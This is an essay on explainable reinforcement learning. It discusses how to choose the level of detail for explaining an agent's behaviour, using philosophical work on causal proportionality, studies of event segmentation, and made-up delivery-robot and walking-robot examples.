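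*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies and matches methods to six questions that users might have, such as how the agent works, why it did something and what it would do if something happened. For example, the review recommends HIGHLIGHTS for showing how an agent works and reward decomposition for explaining why it didn't do something else. But the template "why did the agent do _?" doesn't specify the unit to explain, which could be a single turn or a month of deliveries. Bekkemoen also favoured methods that other researchers had repeatedly extended, which is better evidence that the methods are influential than that they give users correct answers.

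People can also ask about the wrong thing. A supervisor who sees the robot slip may ask about the slip, although the robot took the risk at the junction. Explainers may also have aims other than informing. Miller notes that someone who wants to build trust might prefer a convincing explanation to the most likely one. A salesperson asked whether the robot can be trusted could show a single careful delivery of a vase, which would answer only the much easier question of whether the robot can deliver a vase carefully once.

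### Proportion

A cause should be neither too detailed nor too broad for its effect. James Woodward illustrates this in *Proportionality* (2021) with an example from Stephen Yablo (1992). Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at any red target but no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that she pecked because the target was scarlet is too detailed, since she would have pecked at any shade of red, while saying that she pecked because it had some colour is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one.

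Woodward describes these as two different faults. The broad claim is false because it implies a dependence that doesn't exist. The narrow claim omits a dependence that does. Suppose the robot takes a glass vase by the long route when the short one has a 20% chance of a slip:

| Explanation of the long route | Fault |
|---|---|
| It was carrying a parcel | False, since ordinary parcels go the short way |
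| It was carrying a glass vase | Omits other fragile parcels |
| It was carrying a fragile parcel | Omits the chance of slipping |
| The expected loss from slipping was more than the 4 points saved in time | None at this junction |

The last explanation covers the most cases. The robot prefers the long route when the chance of a slip multiplied by the penalty is more than 4, so the chance must be above 13% for fragile parcels and above 40% for ordinary ones.

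The same reasoning helps when the robot's behaviour is itself the cause. If the supervisor asks why the vase arrived intact, "it took the long route" is about right. A list of motor commands would be too narrow, because the vase would have been as safe if the robot had driven slightly further to the left. Christopher Hitchcock's comment *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* quotes part of Woodward's definition, which compares candidate causes of one target effect. An explainer therefore has to settle what needs explaining before judging whether a cause is proportionate.

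Some philosophers object that a disproportionate explanation can still be true. Woodward discusses a case from Shapiro and Sober in which Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same result. Woodward agrees and treats proportion as a matter of degree, not as a condition for truth. So "it was carrying a vase" is a true but less informative explanation of the robot's choice.

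Deciding how broad a cause should be is harder. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, considers a car that crashes on a bend at 50 mph. One explanation contrasts 50 mph with 20 mph, and another contrasts speeds above 30 mph with lower ones. In both, one value leads to a crash and the other to safety, so requiring different values of the cause to produce different outcomes doesn't favour the broader explanation. Franklin-Hall argues that requiring the cause to cover every possibility instead makes explanations so broad that they are almost empty.

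*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* repeats Franklin-Hall's example of a cause that combines a red target, food, a tickle under the chin and electrical stimulation of the brain. This covers more of the ways to make Sophie the pigeon peck, but it is a worse explanation. One suggested repair is to balance proportion against naturalness, meaning how well a description picks out a real kind of thing rather than an arbitrary collection. Someone explaining an agent to people can similarly prefer units that those people recognise.

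Proportion is also hard to reconcile with summaries. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo point out that it counts against lossy compression, where a simpler model gives up some information about how effects depend on causes. When fragile parcels are rare, "the robot takes the short route" is a lossy summary that may be good enough for someone estimating battery use, but not for someone sending a vase. Kinney and Lombrozo add that Woodward has far less to say about systems that involve chance, such as a robot that slips one time in five.

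According to *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the level of detail scientists choose is a matter of taste. That is partly right, because people's interests determine which effect they want explained. But once the supervisor has asked about fragile parcels, whether an explanation covers them isn't a matter of taste. Proportion also doesn't make larger units better in general. *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) even concludes that proportion is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous.

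Woodward knew of only one systematic set of experiments on the subject, by Lien and Cheng in 2000. They found that considerations like proportion strongly influenced people's causal judgments.

### Units that people recognise

People divide what they see into events. Kurby and Zacks (2008), in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, report that people do this at several time scales at once and group shorter events into longer ones. Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and colleagues had described this nesting in 2001. Someone watching the robot might see a trip to the third floor made up of charging, crossing a hall and waiting for the lift. The article *Event Segmentation* describes the process as automatic and adds that how people segment activity affects what they remember later. An explanation that uses boundaries people already see should therefore be easier to follow, although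 these findings concern perception and memory, not explanations.

People also describe the same action at different levels. In Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory (1987), ringing a doorbell can be described as "moving a finger" or "seeing if someone's home". According to the theory, people prefer the more general description while things go smoothly and turn to the details when they go wrong. Someone supervising a delivery robot might be satisfied with "it delivered the parcel" until a delivery fails. The theory is mainly about people's own actions, so extending it to someone watching a robot is a guess.

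Relying on recognition is a problem because people use assumptions about goals, as well as movement, to decide where events begin and end. A viewer who assumes that the CoinRun agent is trying to reach the coin will see a run towards it as one event. An explanation built on that event would then assume the objective it was supposed to establish. Towers's survey is another reason for caution, since students liked videos of skills that turned out to be barely coherent.

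### Faithfulness to the agent

Bekkemoen points out that a readable policy, such as a decision tree, serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. With an opaque network, an explainer has to find out whether the unit corresponds to anything the agent uses to act, and whether changing it changes the behaviour as expected.

Suppose the robot enters the long corridor with a fragile parcel and, after one step, the floor of the short corridor dries. Carrying on takes 7 more steps and is worth 20 − 7 = 13. Turning back takes 5 steps in total and is worth 20 − 5 = 15. A robot that makes a new decision at every step should turn back, provided it can detect the dry floor and has learned what that means. A robot running an option that ends only at the customer's door will carry on. Both robots make the same eight-step trip on ordinary days, but the explanation "it is running its long-route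 skill" is correct only for the second. Turning back would be good evidence against such a skill, but carrying on would be weaker evidence for it, because a robot that had never learned about dry floors would also carry on.

Faithfulness should limit claims about how an agent decides, but this criterion can be too strict for descriptions of what the agent did. Klissarov and colleagues note that the best policy can always be written in terms of individual actions, so an agent can perform perfectly without internal skills. If explainers could mention only units that exist inside the agent, they would have to describe many competent agents one action at a time, even though "the vase arrived intact because the robot took the long route" is true of both robots.

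### A different cut

An explanation is more trustworthy if it doesn't depend on exactly where the analyst divided the behaviour. In the 40-step delivery, the robot spent 12 steps recharging, 10 crossing a wet floor and 18 waiting for a lift. Suppose it was carrying an ordinary parcel and slipped once on the wet floor. It then lost 20 points during the crossing, 18 during the wait and 12 while recharging, so the crossing appears to have the largest loss. But an analyst who groups steps by speed would combine the recharging and the wait into "standing still", with a loss of 30. Which behaviour has the largest loss therefore depends on the grouping, but the slip accounts for 10 lost points either way.

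An explainer can test which conclusions depend on the segmentation by moving the boundaries a few steps, changing the window length or merging similar segments. This check takes a lot of computation for methods like *TREX*, which has to train a new policy for each cluster.

A description can hold under every way of dividing the robot's behavior simply because it is vague, as "The robot makes deliveries" would. Two divisions may also disagree because they answer different questions. For example, an engineer who wants to shorten the robot's idle time has a good reason to group recharging with waiting.

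Philosophers of causation use "stability" differently, to mean whether a causal relationship still holds when circumstances change. The claim "a slip lowers the score by 10 points" is true however this delivery is divided into units, but it is false for fragile parcels.

### When the criteria conflict

Suppose every fragile parcel in the robot's training had a red label, and the robot learned to respond to the label. The description "it takes fragile parcels the long way" is easy to recognise and predicts every choice in a building where only fragile parcels have red labels. But the robot would also take a box of paper the long way if someone put a red label on it. A customer can rely on the simple description while the labels are reliable, but an engineer who is about to change the labels needs to know what the robot responds to.

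Proportion and recognition can also conflict. The explanation based on expected loss covers more cases than "the parcel was fragile", but a supervisor who only wants to know about the vase may find it harder to use. The simpler explanation is fine if the explainer adds that it assumes a wet floor.

It makes sense to settle first which question the explanation should answer, because nobody can judge whether a unit is in proportion to an effect without knowing the effect. If the explanation is supposed to show how the agent decides, the next step should be to rule out units the agent doesn't use, even if people would recognise them, because they wouldn't be faithful. Proportion and recognition can help to choose among the remaining units, and dividing the behaviour into different units is a final check. This order is based on argument rather than experiment.

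### Three questions about the delivery robot

If the supervisor asks why the robot carrying the vase turned left into the long corridor instead of right into the short one, the unit should be the single action. The explanation is that the long route loses 4 points for time but gains 6 for avoiding slips, compared with the short route. An engineer could check this by putting the robot back at the junction with an ordinary parcel. If the explanation is correct, the robot should turn right.

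If the supervisor asks why a delivery took 40 steps, it helps to cut the episode into segments and compare them with those of another delivery. The longest segment isn't necessarily the explanation. Suppose today's delivery consisted of a 10-step crossing, an 18-step wait for the lift and 12 steps of recharging, while yesterday's had the same crossing and wait but no recharging, and took 28 steps. The wait is today's longest segment, but recharging accounts for all 12 extra steps. If yesterday's delivery had instead included the recharging but only a 3-step wait, it would have taken 25 steps, and the longer wait would explain the difference.

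Someone deciding whether to trust the robot with fragile parcels needs a policy summary limited to those parcels. The summary should separate the conditions that change what the robot does. The robot takes the long route if it has enough battery and charges first if it doesn't. If the battery is too low and the charger is broken, the long route is unavailable and the robot takes the short one, which is worth 10. The summary "Fragile parcels go the long way" would therefore be false in this last case, which a cautious supervisor should know about.

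To decide whether to trust the robot, the supervisor also needs to know how often it slips. If it made 59 fragile deliveries without a slip, the supervisor could rule out a slip rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the deliveries are independent and take place in conditions like those the robot will meet. Collecting these cases requires deliberate tests, because if only one parcel in a hundred is fragile, it would take about 5,900 ordinary deliveries to include 59 fragile ones. Miller reports that people find statistics alone unsatisfying as answers to why-questions, so the supervisor may also want one delivery explained in detail.

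These choices follow from the numbers invented for the robot example. The user studies of summaries and single cases don't establish whether the choices are right, because the explanations they compared often differed in format as well as in unit.

### A walking robot

Suppose a two-legged robot sends commands to its motors 50 times a second and trips on the edge of a mat that it crossed safely the day before. A single command is a poor unit for explaining why it tripped. Each command lasts a fiftieth of a second, whereas the events people keep in mind seem to last from about one second to tens of minutes. A single command also makes almost no difference to the return, as Tallec and colleagues' result on short actions would suggest.

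A stride is a better unit. Suppose a stride lasts one second, or 50 commands, and the edge of the mat is 3 centimetres high. Yesterday the robot lifted its foot 4 centimetres, but today it lifted it only 2 and tripped. "Its foot was lower than the edge of the mat" explains the trip at the right level of detail. Giving the exact height of 2 centimetres is too specific, because the robot would also have tripped at 1 centimetre, and "it was walking" is too general. The explanation holds whether the analyst starts each stride when the left foot lands or when the right foot does. An engineer could test it in a simulation by raising the foot to 4 centimetres in that stride and leaving the rest of the walk unchanged.

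The network may still contain nothing that corresponds to a stride. If it reads joint positions and speeds and computes the next command, the rhythm can come from its repeated interaction with the body. The engineer can say that a low foot caused the trip, but would need evidence that the robot chooses its strides before saying that it chose a low one. Finding out why the foot was low would mean looking at shorter stretches of behaviour, for example to see whether a weak motor failed to carry out its commands.

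### Moving between levels

Since people want different amounts of detail at different times, an explainer could offer several units and let them choose. Baier and colleagues mention robotics methods that switch between explaining the task and explaining the motion. For example, a supervisor could start with "it delivered the vase by the long route". Asking "how?" would lead to the turn at the junction and then to the motor commands, while asking "what for?" would lead to the goal of protecting the vase.

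When a skill fails, an explanation that covers both the skill and the movements within it would be useful. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors but meets a stuck one, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. "The door-opening skill failed" identifies the skill that needs attention, but an engineer would have to look at the movements to repair it.

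Offering explanations at every level takes work. A ten-minute walk by the two-legged robot contains 600 strides and 30,000 commands. Explaining each one in advance would be wasteful, and explaining them on request would make people wait. The explainer also has to check each level separately, because an explanation that is faithful for strides may be wrong for commands. And people need to know when to ask for more, but an explanation that sounds complete, like the one that left out the busy doorway, gives them no reason to ask.

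Explaining can also interfere with the task. Baier and colleagues point out that an agent could treat giving an explanation as one more action, which raises the question of when to give it. If the delivery robot had to stand still for three steps to explain its turn, it would lose 3 points, more than the 2 it gained by choosing the better route. It could explain the turn after the delivery instead, unless the supervisor needed the explanation in time to stop the robot.

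Finally, correct explanations at different levels don't always combine into another correct explanation. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a case in which a dog bites a man's right hand, so he pushes a detonator with his left hand and a bomb explodes. The bite explains why he used his left hand, but not why the bomb exploded. Similarly, a trolley parked on the right of the long corridor might make the robot keep to the left and then deliver the vase intact. The trolley explains which side the robot took, but not why the vase arrived intact. That was because the robot took the long route, and the vase would have been just as safe on the other side.
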